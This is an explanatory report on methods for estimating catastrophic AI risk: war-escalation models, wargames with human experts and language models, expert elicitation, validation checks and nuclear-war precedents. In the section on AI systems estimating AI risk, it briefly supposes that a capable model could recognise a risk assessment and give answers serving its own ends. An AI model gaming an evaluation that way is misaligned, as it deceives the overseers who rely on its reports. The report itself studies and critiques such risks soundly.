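Kempkey and colleagues wanted to know whether smaller wars deserve more attention as a source of catastrophic risk from AI. Their category covers civil wars, proxy wars and any other conflict that does not set great powers directly against each other. They modelled direct escalation as a product of four factors:

great-power wars per year = smaller wars per year × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate towards a direct clash × (1 − share that leaders manage to de-escalate)

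(They write the left side as a conditional probability, but because the first factor is a rate, the product is an expected number of wars per year.)

They did not fill in the numbers, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that two smaller wars a year could plausibly attract great powers, that rivals join opposite sides in 25% of them, that 40% of those escalate dangerously, and that leaders defuse 95% of the dangerous ones. The result is

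2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01

or one great-power war a century. If leaders defused only 90%, the risk would double. By contrast, raising the share that escalate by the same five percentage points, from 40% to 45%, would increase the risk by only an eighth. The last factor therefore needs the most precise estimate, and it is also the one for which history offers the least help. With a success rate of 95%, there is a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without a great-power war. With 90%, the chance is still 41%. The Cold War record cannot tell an assessor which of the two is closer to the truth.

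There is some data on the middle factors, but it only loosely matches them. Studies of alliances found that states honoured 23–30% of all their treaty obligations in wartime but about 75% of specific military commitments, so the estimate can change threefold depending on which obligations are counted. In 58 cases where a great power had promised to defend an ally, the adversary still escalated 41.4% of the time. However, an attack on an ally does not necessarily lead to a clash between great powers.

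Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War by successfully managing a risk that was continuously high. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and officers had to assess each one. Leaders usually had hours to decide, direct lines to the other side and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. They could also restrain the smaller forces they backed, or let them act without being drawn in. AI might weaken these protections, for instance if an autonomous weapon attacks a great power's ship by mistake or a faked video circulates while leaders are trying to negotiate, but it might also improve early warning and communication.

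The factors may not be independent either. A great power that fights through a proxy can deny its role and back down without humiliation, so deeper involvement may come with less escalation. If so, multiplying the factors' averages would overstate the risk.

A second model covers wars that do not grow directly out of a smaller one:

great-power wars per year = instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

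The instability effect is a multiplier. A value of 1 means that smaller wars don't affect relations between great powers, and a higher value means that they harm those relations. They may do so by damaging trust, rearranging alliances or giving states a place to test new weapons. In Ukraine, one AI system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, and other armed forces are watching. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of such systems, but they leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones have so far arguably favoured the defender.

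To add the two results together, an assessor needs a baseline that excludes crises caused by smaller wars. Historical lists of crises include many of these, so using such a list unadjusted would count the same wars twice.

### Shared causes and ratings without sizes

Five variables appear in both models. Kempkey and colleagues recommend studying them first because a change in any of them would affect several pathways.

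| Shared variable | Effect on direct escalation | Effect on the background risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Disinformation makes it harder to negotiate a way out | Great powers trust each other less |
| Time to decide | Autonomous weapons leave less room for human judgement | Crises move faster than diplomacy |
| Great powers' perception of threat | They are readier to join a particular war | Tension between them rises over the years |
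| Spread of capabilities | Armed groups fight more dangerous wars, which attract great powers | The military balance between great powers shifts |
| Erosion of norms | Joining a war and escalating it become more acceptable | Crises start and escalate more easily |

These variables also create dependence between risks. If leaders have less time to decide, more conflicts may escalate and fewer may be defused in the same years. Kempkey and colleagues did not model such interactions. They warn that treating the pathways separately understates the total where pathways reinforce each other and overstates it where two pathways describe the same trend.

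Instead of giving numbers, they used the verbal scale of British intelligence analysts to rate how each factor would change as AI advances. For example, they judged it "likely" (a probability of 55–75% on that scale) that a larger share of conflicts involving great powers will escalate. Another of their ratings, "somewhat likely", is not on the scale. They stress that a rating expresses confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. A rating of "likely" could therefore fit very different increases in risk. In the invented example, an increase in escalation from 40% to 41% would raise the risk from 0.01 to 0.01025 wars a year, while an increase to 80% would raise it to 0.02. An assessor can use the ratings to decide what to investigate, but multiplying 0.65 by 0.65 because two factors are "likely" to rise would give a meaningless number.

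For terrorism, they used a similar product of attempts, success rate and severity. They declined to do this for loss of control over AI, where they thought the mechanisms too speculative for even rough parameters, which would create false precision. They describe three ways in which a smaller war might contribute:

- Commanders under pressure may deploy a system before anyone has made it safe.
- A government short of staff may give it access and authority that people used to have.
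- In a war zone, outsiders may be unable to notice a failure, trace it to the AI or reach the machines to shut them down.

Each of these could also have the opposite effect. A commander whose life depends on a weapon may prefer a predictable one, and AI may help a weak administration supervise its own forces. When even the direction of an effect is uncertain, a single number would hide the most important uncertainty. An assessor can still ask what would have to be true for the risk to matter, for example that safer systems really are slower or less capable.

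All of these judgements also assume that smaller states and armed groups gain access to highly capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

### Exercises with human players

In a wargame, people play leaders or their advisers and respond to an invented crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An American carrier group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and each team advises the president on how to respond and when to allow the use of a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of their advice, and a misfire has caused casualties on the Chinese vessels. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well the crew was trained and whether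 China then tried to escalate.

China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If this is how real advisers behave, a better test result for an AI weapon might not change what they recommend. But 48 teams are too few to rule out an effect. With 24 teams in each group, if half of one group chose some action, nearly 90% of the other would have to choose it for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

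Strategists have also played games about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and companies. The facilitators repeatedly saw international agreements form and then come under strain. They also found that cybersecurity was often crucial and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These observations can help an assessor notice events missing from a pathway, such as the theft of a model or the collapse of a treaty.

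Counting outcomes in such games is a poor way to estimate probabilities. If none of 48 teams started a nuclear war, the true rate for such teams could still be as high as 6%, a large risk for such an event. Designers write scenarios that force hard choices, so the results apply only to crises of that kind and don't show how often such crises occur. Games with the same rules and facilitators are not fully independent, so they provide less information than the same number of separate crises would. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may act differently from leaders in a real crisis.

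Comparisons within a game are more useful than totals. Among the teams that Lamparth and colleagues observed, 94% of those that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second, compared with 65% (95% interval 50% to 78%) of those that first tried to calm the situation. An assessor could reasonably conclude that early restraint is associated with less aggression later, but should not use 65% in a model as the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, because every team in this game faced the consequences of a deadly misfire.

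### Language models as players

A researcher can run thousands of games with language models in a few days, which avoids the problem of small samples. Running more games gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, but it doesn't show whether people behave the same way, which several studies have tried to test.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students in American MBA programmes who had the same background material and choices. The four simulations were about the Middle East, US-China rivalry over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or an organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, each from three to six options. The table shows how often a model chose the same option as the students.

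| Model | Round 1 (63 choices) | Round 2 (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time, so no model clearly did better than chance in the second round.

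Solopova and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently, but there are at least two other explanations. The wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round, so the second round contains only the harder cases. The students also discussed the first round's results before they chose again, whereas the published prompt requests both rounds at once, which gives a model no chance to respond to what the other countries did. The study also did not measure how often a second group of students would agree with the first. If they had agreed only half of the time, 54% would be as good as anyone could expect.

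Lamparth and colleagues had a larger human sample and older models. They compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions, and found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models matched people on fewer actions, so an assessor shouldn't assume that newer models will be better substitutes. The models were also less likely than people to stay restrained:

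| Players | Aggressive in move 2 after an aggressive move 1 | Aggressive in move 2 after a de-escalatory move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

When the researchers had a model write out a team's discussion, the imaginary experts made short statements and rarely disagreed. Asking for more disagreement did not help. This matters because real advisers sometimes talk a leader out of a bad idea.

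The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

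| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the last column represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear attack or threat into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so in one game.

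Eight options involved some concession, and no model chose any. The mildest action they took, in 6.9% of choices, was to return to the starting position. Human leaders do make concessions. In 1962, Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. A simulated leader that never concedes could not have reached that settlement, so using Payne's frequencies as forecasts would greatly overstate the danger. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

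Time limits seemed to make a large difference. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, the result is a good reason to test how deadlines affect human players, especially since Kempkey and colleagues list shorter decision times among their shared variables.

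GPT-5.2 also took part in the simulations with MBA students, where it justified its choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. The same model can apparently act diplomatically or take nuclear risks, depending on the scenario and the options it is given.

The choice of model also matters. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented 15 models with 1,535 risky situations, many of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the option with the best joint result in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%. The study tested the models' own choices rather than their ability to imitate ministers. Even so, an assessor who asks a model whether states will race could get opposite answers from different models.

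Averaging over several models does not solve this, because they share some biases. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, put 400 foreign policy scenarios to seven older models and swapped the countries involved. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Jensen and colleagues point out that such questions have no objectively correct answer, so the difference is not necessarily an error. But a simulated Chinese leader may be calmer than a simulated American one for reasons unrelated to either government.

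For now, assessors cannot use models' behaviour to estimate how likely leaders are to act in a given way. Models can help assessors find sequences of events that nobody had considered, or try out a scenario before inviting human experts to play it. A model's tendencies are direct evidence only when a government takes advice from it, because the model is then part of the system being assessed. In that case, the assessor should test the version that the government uses, with and without deadlines.

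### One leader's temperament

One objection to structural models is that a single person can outweigh every structural factor. During the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur wanted to extend the fighting into China, and President Truman refused. Both men faced the same enemy with the same forces. A model that included only the military balance and the alliances would have made the same prediction whichever of them had been president.

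The evidence supports part of this objection. Kempkey and colleagues cite research showing that dictatorships built around one person are significantly more likely to start military disputes. This suggests that individuals matter, but that institutions, which an assessor can observe, determine how much. Simulations with language models help little here. When Lamparth and colleagues described all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths", the models' choices did not change significantly.

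An assessor can take a leader's character into account without predicting it, by making a separate conditional estimate for each kind of leader, as for calm and crisis years. Suppose that an AI system for military planning shortens the time that leaders have to decide. The assessor would estimate how this changes the risk under each kind of leader.

| Leader | Crises that become wars without the system | With the system | Increase |
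|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 3% | 1 percentage point |
| Reckless | 20% | 30% | 10 percentage points |

A reckless leader makes the increase in risk ten times larger, but this may not affect the decision. If the government would accept an increase of at most half a point, the system is unacceptable under either leader. If it would accept five points, the decision depends on the probability *q* that the leader is reckless. The average increase is 1 + 9*q* points, which is below five if *q* is under 44%.

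A reckless leader probably also provokes more crises, so the annual risk differs by more than the table suggests, and the assessor needs a separate crisis rate for each type of leader. The range may be wide enough to include every possible decision. In that case, the sceptic is right that the estimate cannot settle the matter, and the government has to decide whether it would accept the system under the worse leader.

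It should probably ask that question anyway if the system will be in service for long. A president may leave office within four years, while a planning system could serve several unknown successors. For a decision about the next six months, the assessor knows who the leaders are and can use their past conduct. Officials who are unwilling to write that their own president is reckless can instead describe the condition by behaviour, for instance "a leader who has ordered strikes against military advice", and leave readers to judge whether it applies.

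## Checking whether the combined estimate can be trusted

An assessor can combine estimates of the behaviour of attackers, staff, rival states and leaders into one figure, such as the 0.051 blackouts a year in the electricity case. Critics doubt that such a figure deserves any trust. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that AI catastrophes have not happened, so there are no records of them. Waiting for such records would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help prevent the catastrophes.

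The inputs also rest largely on judgement, and readers can't tell from a precise result how uncertain it is. Suppose each of the four inputs behind the calm-year figure of 0.03 blackouts could be wrong by a factor of two. If all the errors pushed the result in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.002 or as high as 0.48.

Publishing an estimate may also change the behaviour it describes. If a government announces a high risk of blackouts and the network operator hires more staff in response, a decade without blackouts does not show whether the estimate was wrong. An estimate can even bring about what it predicts. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a country that rates the harm from a catastrophe at 5 will pause only if it is at least 41% confident that its rival will too, so an official report that put this chance at 30% could start the race.

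An assessor can partly deal with the last problem by stating the conditions the estimate assumes, for example "0.03 blackouts a year if the network keeps its present staff". If the network then hires more people, the estimate no longer applies, but that doesn't show it was wrong. However, adding conditions makes the estimate even harder to test.

None of the available checks can prove that a combined estimate is accurate, but each can expose certain kinds of error.

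### Lesser incidents and single steps

*Backtesting* means applying a model to a past period and comparing its predictions with what happened. Backtesting predictions of the catastrophe itself takes far too long. If the predicted rate is 0.051 blackouts a year, an assessor would need about 59 years without a blackout to reject the prediction as too high with 95% confidence.

Less serious incidents provide evidence sooner. The same model predicts two attempted attacks in a calm year, or ten in five calm years. If the prediction were right and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing 20 or more in that time would be only about 0.3%, so a count that high would be good evidence that the model underestimates attackers. But it would be little evidence of how often the staff's response fails, because ten attempts produce only 0.3 successful intrusions on average.

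Even this limited kind of backtesting depends on the same patchy records of attacks as the estimates. Jackson and colleagues add that databases of software flaws typically do not record whether attackers used AI. The comparison with a world without AI will also get harder as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Eventually, the only way to measure what AI adds may be a trial in which some participants have to work without it.

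Such trials can also test a single step of a model, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. The Halden study did this for human error by comparing predictions with how reactor crews performed. The assessor has to write down the estimate before seeing the trial's result, and only then use the result to improve the model. If the result had been built into the model from the start, agreement between the estimate and the result would not be evidence that the model works.

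Testing a step can still require a large trial. In SaferAI's pilot study, the highest estimate for the language models of the time was that they raised the chance of success from 25% to 35%. A trial would need about 330 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, whereas the RAND trial on hacking had 157 in total. Some steps can't be tested in a trial at all, and Murray and colleagues give the example of a leading state's hackers spying on a weapons manufacturer. Trials are also limited to existing AI systems, while an assessor often needs an estimate for the next one.

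Even if every step passes its test, the combined estimate can be wrong because the steps may depend on each other. To test for this in the electricity case, an assessor would need data on attempts and failed responses from the same years, including some crisis years.

Jackson and colleagues think it is easier to track a model's assumptions over time. For each input, the assessor records the evidence, how confident they are in it, and what news would cast doubt on the assumption. If the model assumes that backups fail 20% of the time but they fail in three out of five drills, somebody should notice and revise the estimate. This catches assumptions that have become outdated, but not those that were wrong from the start and that no later event contradicts.

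### Stable rankings

The earlier test, which varied the electricity model's inputs one at a time, is an example of *sensitivity analysis*. This kind of analysis shows which inputs deserve further study. It can also show that the result changes greatly across an input's plausible range. The assessor should then report the range of results, because a single figure would be misleading. Sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs in the model, so it cannot reveal a missing cause.

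A related check is whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Importance can be measured with the *Shapley value*, the share of a change due to each input, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could change. For inputs that are multiplied together, it gives the same logarithmic shares as the earlier misuse example. Both panels of the table use invented numbers, and the first uses the multipliers from that example.

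| Input | First panel: multiplier | Share of increase | Second panel: multiplier | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1.2 | 13% | 1.3 | 11% |
| Attempts per group | 1.5 | 30% | 2 | 30% |
| Chance of success | 1.8 | 43% | 3 | 47% |
| Harm per success | 1.2 | 13% | 1.3 | 11% |
| Expected harm | 3.9 | | 10.1 | |

The panels' totals differ by a factor of 2.6, but both panels rank the chance of success as most important, followed by the number of attempts. An assessor could reasonably study these two first. Jackson and colleagues interpret a stable ranking as a sign that a model is internally coherent, not that it matches reality. If both panels learned about criminals from the same misleading reports, they could agree on the ranking and both be wrong.

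Jackson and colleagues extend this reasoning to models with different structures. They argue that for many decisions, it matters more whether the same safeguard helps most in each model than whether any of them gives the right total. The next table compares the electricity model with a simpler one that includes only calm years.

| Safeguard | Blackouts a year, model with crises | Blackouts a year, calm years only |
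|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| Backups that never fail | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Half as many missed alarms | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Restricted access to the AI in a crisis, so that 1% of attempts succeed | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Reducing missed alarms ranks first in both models, so a manager could start there without settling how often crises happen. Restricting access ranks a close second in one model and has no effect in the other. This difference shows that the case for the restriction depends entirely on crises.

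However, the two models use the same figures for staff and backups. If the backups failed 60% of the time instead of 20%, better backups would be the best safeguard in both models, and their agreement on missed alarms would have been a shared mistake. Agreement is more convincing when separate teams build the models from separate evidence.

Jackson and colleagues argue for this but have not demonstrated it for AI. They compare it with weather forecasting, where researchers combine several models and give more weight to those with better records. Weather forecasters can check each model's accuracy every day, but nobody can score a model of AI catastrophes this way. A ranking also can't establish whether the risk is acceptable. Even with the best safeguard in the table, the model with crises predicts 0.034 blackouts a year, which is too many if the limit is 0.01.

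### How experts have performed

Much of the evidence for these models comes from experts. Researchers cannot yet score the experts' answers about AI against actual catastrophes, but they can check whether the experts understood the question and whether their answers are consistent.

Experts misunderstand questions often enough to matter. For the pilot study, Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts' answers because discussions after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. An answer of "40%" alone would not have revealed this. The experts had seven and a half minutes to study each task and make a first estimate. They started from a figure of 25%, which was a judgement by professional forecasters, so any error in it may have affected all their answers.

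In the later study of ransomware, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 estimates, one for every combination of ten inputs and five tasks. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the stated baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all the tasks linked to one input, although the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

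Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, since an expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average, calculated for each expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

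Generalist forecasters with good records on other questions are a possible alternative. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought such forecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks. It is unclear whether their skill extends to something as technical as one step of a cyberattack. An assessor could test this by asking both groups questions whose answers will be known within months, such as how many ransomware attacks a security company will record. Good results would justify more trust in the generalists' forecasts on similar questions, but would be weaker evidence that they can forecast events that have never occurred.

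### Asking AI systems to estimate AI risk

SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed with human experts about quantities such as the number of attackers, and some of their answers were also inconsistent with each other. The researchers told the language model simulating the experts that a hypothetical AI could solve a given task and all easier ones. The model's estimates should therefore never have fallen when the given task was harder, but sometimes they did.

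This may be because the language model's estimates depended too much on how closely a task resembled the attack, or because the researchers ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts also saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. Still, an assessor can include such logical checks in every simulated survey, and discard any answers that fail or ask those questions again.

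The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps because their five professional profiles were too similar. Adding more profiles would narrow the calculated margin of error without necessarily adding knowledge. A second round of estimates, which usually helps human panels, did not improve the results.

Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper concern that the estimate is circular, because the language model producing it is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If language models have learned from their training data that AI is of little use for a certain kind of attack, and it turns out to be useful, the estimate for that attack will be too low. A more capable system might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that serve its own ends. Using a model from another company would help with the second problem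 more than the first, because different companies' models learn from much of the same material.

Some simulated estimates can still be useful despite this circularity. Jackson and colleagues mention ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, as a possible basis for testing simulated experts, but it does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most here. Assessors could also have human experts answer a random sample of the simulated questions in every scenario. SaferAI compared human and simulated answers in only one of its nine scenarios. Until assessors have made these comparisons, simulated experts are better suited to finding the inputs that a human panel should estimate than to replacing the panel. Jackson and colleagues also note that policymakers may distrust simulated experts even where they perform well.

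### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the closest precedent for a combined AI estimate. It estimated how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles in the false belief that the other had attacked. Like an AI catastrophe, such a war requires a technical failure, people who misinterpret it and a leader who acts on that misinterpretation, and neither has a record of past catastrophes.

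Barrett and colleagues started from the American warning system and assumed that the Russian system works in roughly the same way. When one sensor indicates a possible attack, operators investigate. If a different type of sensor confirms it, the alarm moves to a second stage. If the operators then have high confidence in the warning, it reaches the president, who may have only minutes to decide. In a crisis, a single alarm may reach the president if nobody can explain it in time. International tension therefore affects several steps at once, as in the electricity case.

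| Input | Values | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms a year | 43 to 255 | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-stage alarms a year | 0 or 2 | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US-Russia crisis in a given year | 0% to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |

The hardest input to estimate was the chance that a leader would launch after a false alarm, which has never happened. Barrett and colleagues used a standard formula for such cases, which assumes that all probabilities are equally plausible at first. If an event then fails to occur in *n* opportunities, its average estimated probability is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). They knew of only one opportunity, in 1995, when Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile. With *n* = 1, the formula gives one in three, a result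 that reflects the lack of evidence more than any knowledge of how presidents would act.

A simulation with 10,000 runs produced these annual probabilities of a mistaken launch:

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Changing one assumption about leaders halves the mean and reduces the median by two thirds.

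Barrett and colleagues compared their result with the historical record of 37 years without a mistaken launch. That record would make a model with a mean above about 8% a year implausible, and theirs was well below that. They acknowledged that many readers would find 8% too high to be a useful test. The chance of 37 years without a mistaken launch is about 7% if the annual probability is 7%, 47% if it is 2%, and 99% if it is 0.02%. The record is therefore evidence against the top of the range but does little to distinguish between the other values.

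Barrett and colleagues also compared their result with that of Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who put the probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. This agrees with their median of 0.9%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman's work and because his figure covers every route to nuclear war, while theirs covers only mistaken launches. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, put the annual chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. That is less than half of Barrett and colleagues' first median for mistaken launches alone, so the two estimates cannot both be right about the same period.

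Another result shows why an assessor has to understand the method behind a figure. Barrett and colleagues found that assuming fewer false alarms in the past did not reduce the estimated risk proportionally. In a simplified version of their calculation, suppose that 30 second-stage alarms occurred in 37 years and none reached a leader. The formula gives each alarm a 1 in 32 chance of doing so, which makes 30 ÷ 37 × 1/32 = 0.025 such events a year. With only 15 alarms, the chance for each rises to 1 in 17, and the total is 0.024. Halving the number of alarms barely changes the estimate because each harmless alarm is also evidence that operators handle alarms well. Better sensors could still reduce the risk, since preventing future alarms does not erase the evidence from past ones.

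The ranking of safeguards held up better than the totals. Barrett and colleagues considered keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time to decide, and taking nuclear forces off alert half the time, in a way the other side cannot detect.

| Measure | Median annual risk if leaders might launch at any time | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
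|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country off alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both off alert half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving both countries' submarines reduces the risk most under either assumption, even though the totals differ threefold. This supports the claim that rankings can be more robust than absolute figures, but the evidence comes from two versions of one model rather than two separately built models. Part of the result also follows directly from the assumptions. In the model, a country that is off alert cannot launch by mistake, so keeping both countries off alert half of the time has to cut the risk by about half. Barrett and colleagues also warned of dangers they had not included, such as that a country might promise to keep its submarines away and then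 use them for a surprise attack. If this danger were large enough, the ranking could change.

Hellman had called for prestigious scientific bodies to estimate the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail. His proposal led to a study that Congress ordered from the US National Academies, according to a member of the study committee in a publication from the research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), did not endorse any single probability. The committee found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" and noted that, for some parts of the risk, expert judgement is often all that is available. It advised analysts to state their assumptions and show how these affect the results. It also concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating the absolute risk.

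The second phase of the National Academies' study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), recommended making analyses open enough for outsiders to inspect their assumptions and models. Such openness is harder when adversaries can also read the analysis. Barrett and colleagues had used simple assumptions about how a terrorist attack might resemble a missile strike, partly to avoid helping terrorists, and accepted that this could make their estimate less accurate.

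None of this proves that combined estimates improve decisions. Research on inadvertent nuclear war has decades of false-alarm records to draw on, yet RAND observed that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk.

### Leaving a factor out

A common reply to the whole objection is that an assessor who leaves a factor out still gives it a value implicitly. Leaving a multiplier out of a product sets it to 1, and leaving a scenario off a list sets its probability to zero. An assessor who leaves crises out of the electricity case in effect assumes they never happen, and gets 0.03 blackouts a year instead of 0.051.

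Barrett and colleagues, for example, noted that several earlier analysts of nuclear risk had considered only false alarms during crises. This implicitly set the chance of a mistaken launch in calm periods to zero, which halves the mean risk in Barrett and colleagues' model. Some of the analysts may have been able to defend this assumption, but readers could not question it because it was never written down.

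The reply works against anyone who presents a partial total as the whole risk. Leaving out the chance of an international crisis treats it as zero, which hardly anyone would claim it is, so even a rough range such as 5% to 20% of years is an improvement. The reply also works against a regulator who approves a system after hearing that human behaviour is too uncertain to model, because approving it treats the unmodelled part of the risk as small enough to accept.

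But even if the hidden value may be wrong, as the reply suggests, the assessor's own number may be no better. Suppose nobody knows whether an AI system for early warning would double the risk of a mistaken launch or halve it. An assessor who considers both equally likely could average the two multipliers, 2 and 0.5, to get 1.25 and report a 25% increase. Yet no expert believes the increase would be 25%, and readers might mistake the figure for a measured effect. It would be more honest to describe both mechanisms and say that the direction of the effect is unknown.

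The reply also does not apply to an assessor who reports no total. Such an assessor can write that the risk is 0.03 blackouts a year in calm conditions, that a crisis would probably increase it, and that the size of the increase is unknown. This does not assign a value to the crisis, as long as anyone who quotes the number includes the warning. A qualitative statement is also better when publishing a probability could cause the event, as in the trust dilemma. Describing what inspectors saw in a rival's data centres would give a government the evidence without a figure that it might treat as a verdict.

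Words can also mislead, because two experts may agree that a risk is "moderate" when one means 1% and the other 20%. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions, but published them partly so that experts could identify where they disagree. Rounding is a sensible compromise. Barrett and colleagues gave most of their results to one significant digit, and an assessor in the electricity case could report "roughly 0.02 to 0.2 blackouts a year" instead of 0.051.

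When an assessor could only guess at even a rough range for a factor, they can still report the value at which the decision would change. In the electricity case, that value is one crisis year in three. A regulator who approves the system is assuming that crises are rarer than that, even if nobody has estimated how often they happen, and the assessor can state this assumption in writing before the regulator signs.

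## Who does the work, what it costs and how the result is used

An assessment can pass every available check and still be useless because it arrives after the AI system's release. Critics of the wider estimate expect this to happen regularly, since models of people and states need more time, expertise and data than tests of an AI system. Anthropic, for example, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and on Claude Opus 5 in July, so an assessor who needed four months per system would fall further behind with each release.

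### Time and money

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but some outside evaluators have had less than a week before a release, or no access at all. SaferAI took eight weeks to obtain estimates from human experts for one cyberattack scenario. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a finished risk report. The tests, the expert estimates and the review would take about 16 weeks if done one after another.

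However, many of the human inputs do not depend on which model comes next. An assessor can study how often criminals attack hospitals, or how often tired reviewers approve a bad command, long before a developer finishes training. If a mapping from test scores to risk like SaferAI's already exists, only the tests and the review remain, which take about eight weeks. But the experts have to start again if the new model can do more than the hardest task they considered, or if attackers have changed their behaviour. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop generally wanted such changes to trigger an update, rather than a fixed calendar alone.

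The Code also lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The exemption helps with small updates but rarely with a company's most capable new model.

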